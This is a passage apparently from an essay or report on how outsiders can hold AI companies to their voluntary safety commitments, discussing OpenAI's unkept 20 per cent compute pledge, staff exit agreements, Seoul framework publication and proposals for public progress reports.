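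A simple count of broken promises is unfair to companies that were specific. OpenAI looks worse than Amazon in the table at the start of this section mainly because it gave a number and Amazon did not. If readers penalize only broken promises, companies have a reason to make fewer promises. Readers should probably give a company some credit for a definite promise even when it fails to keep it, because they can at least learn something from the failure.

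Holding a company to even a definite promise requires finding out what it did. Current and former employees took some risk to reveal what happened with the computing power and the test in India. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, partly because OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork. If the agreements had prevented such criticism, the UK might still have only OpenAI's account of the 20 per cent pledge.

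Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish something by a certain date. In February 2025, anyone could see which Seoul signatories had published a safety framework. But such a promise is easy to check only because it concerns a document, and a company can publish an excellent framework without following it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report publicly, perhaps six months after making a set of commitments, on what they have done about each one. Covering every commitment is important because even a long report can leave some out. OpenAI's 2025 update, for example, runs to several pages and includes achievements as minor as a telephone number for reaching ChatGPT, but omits both the 20 per cent pledge and the Deployment Safety Board.
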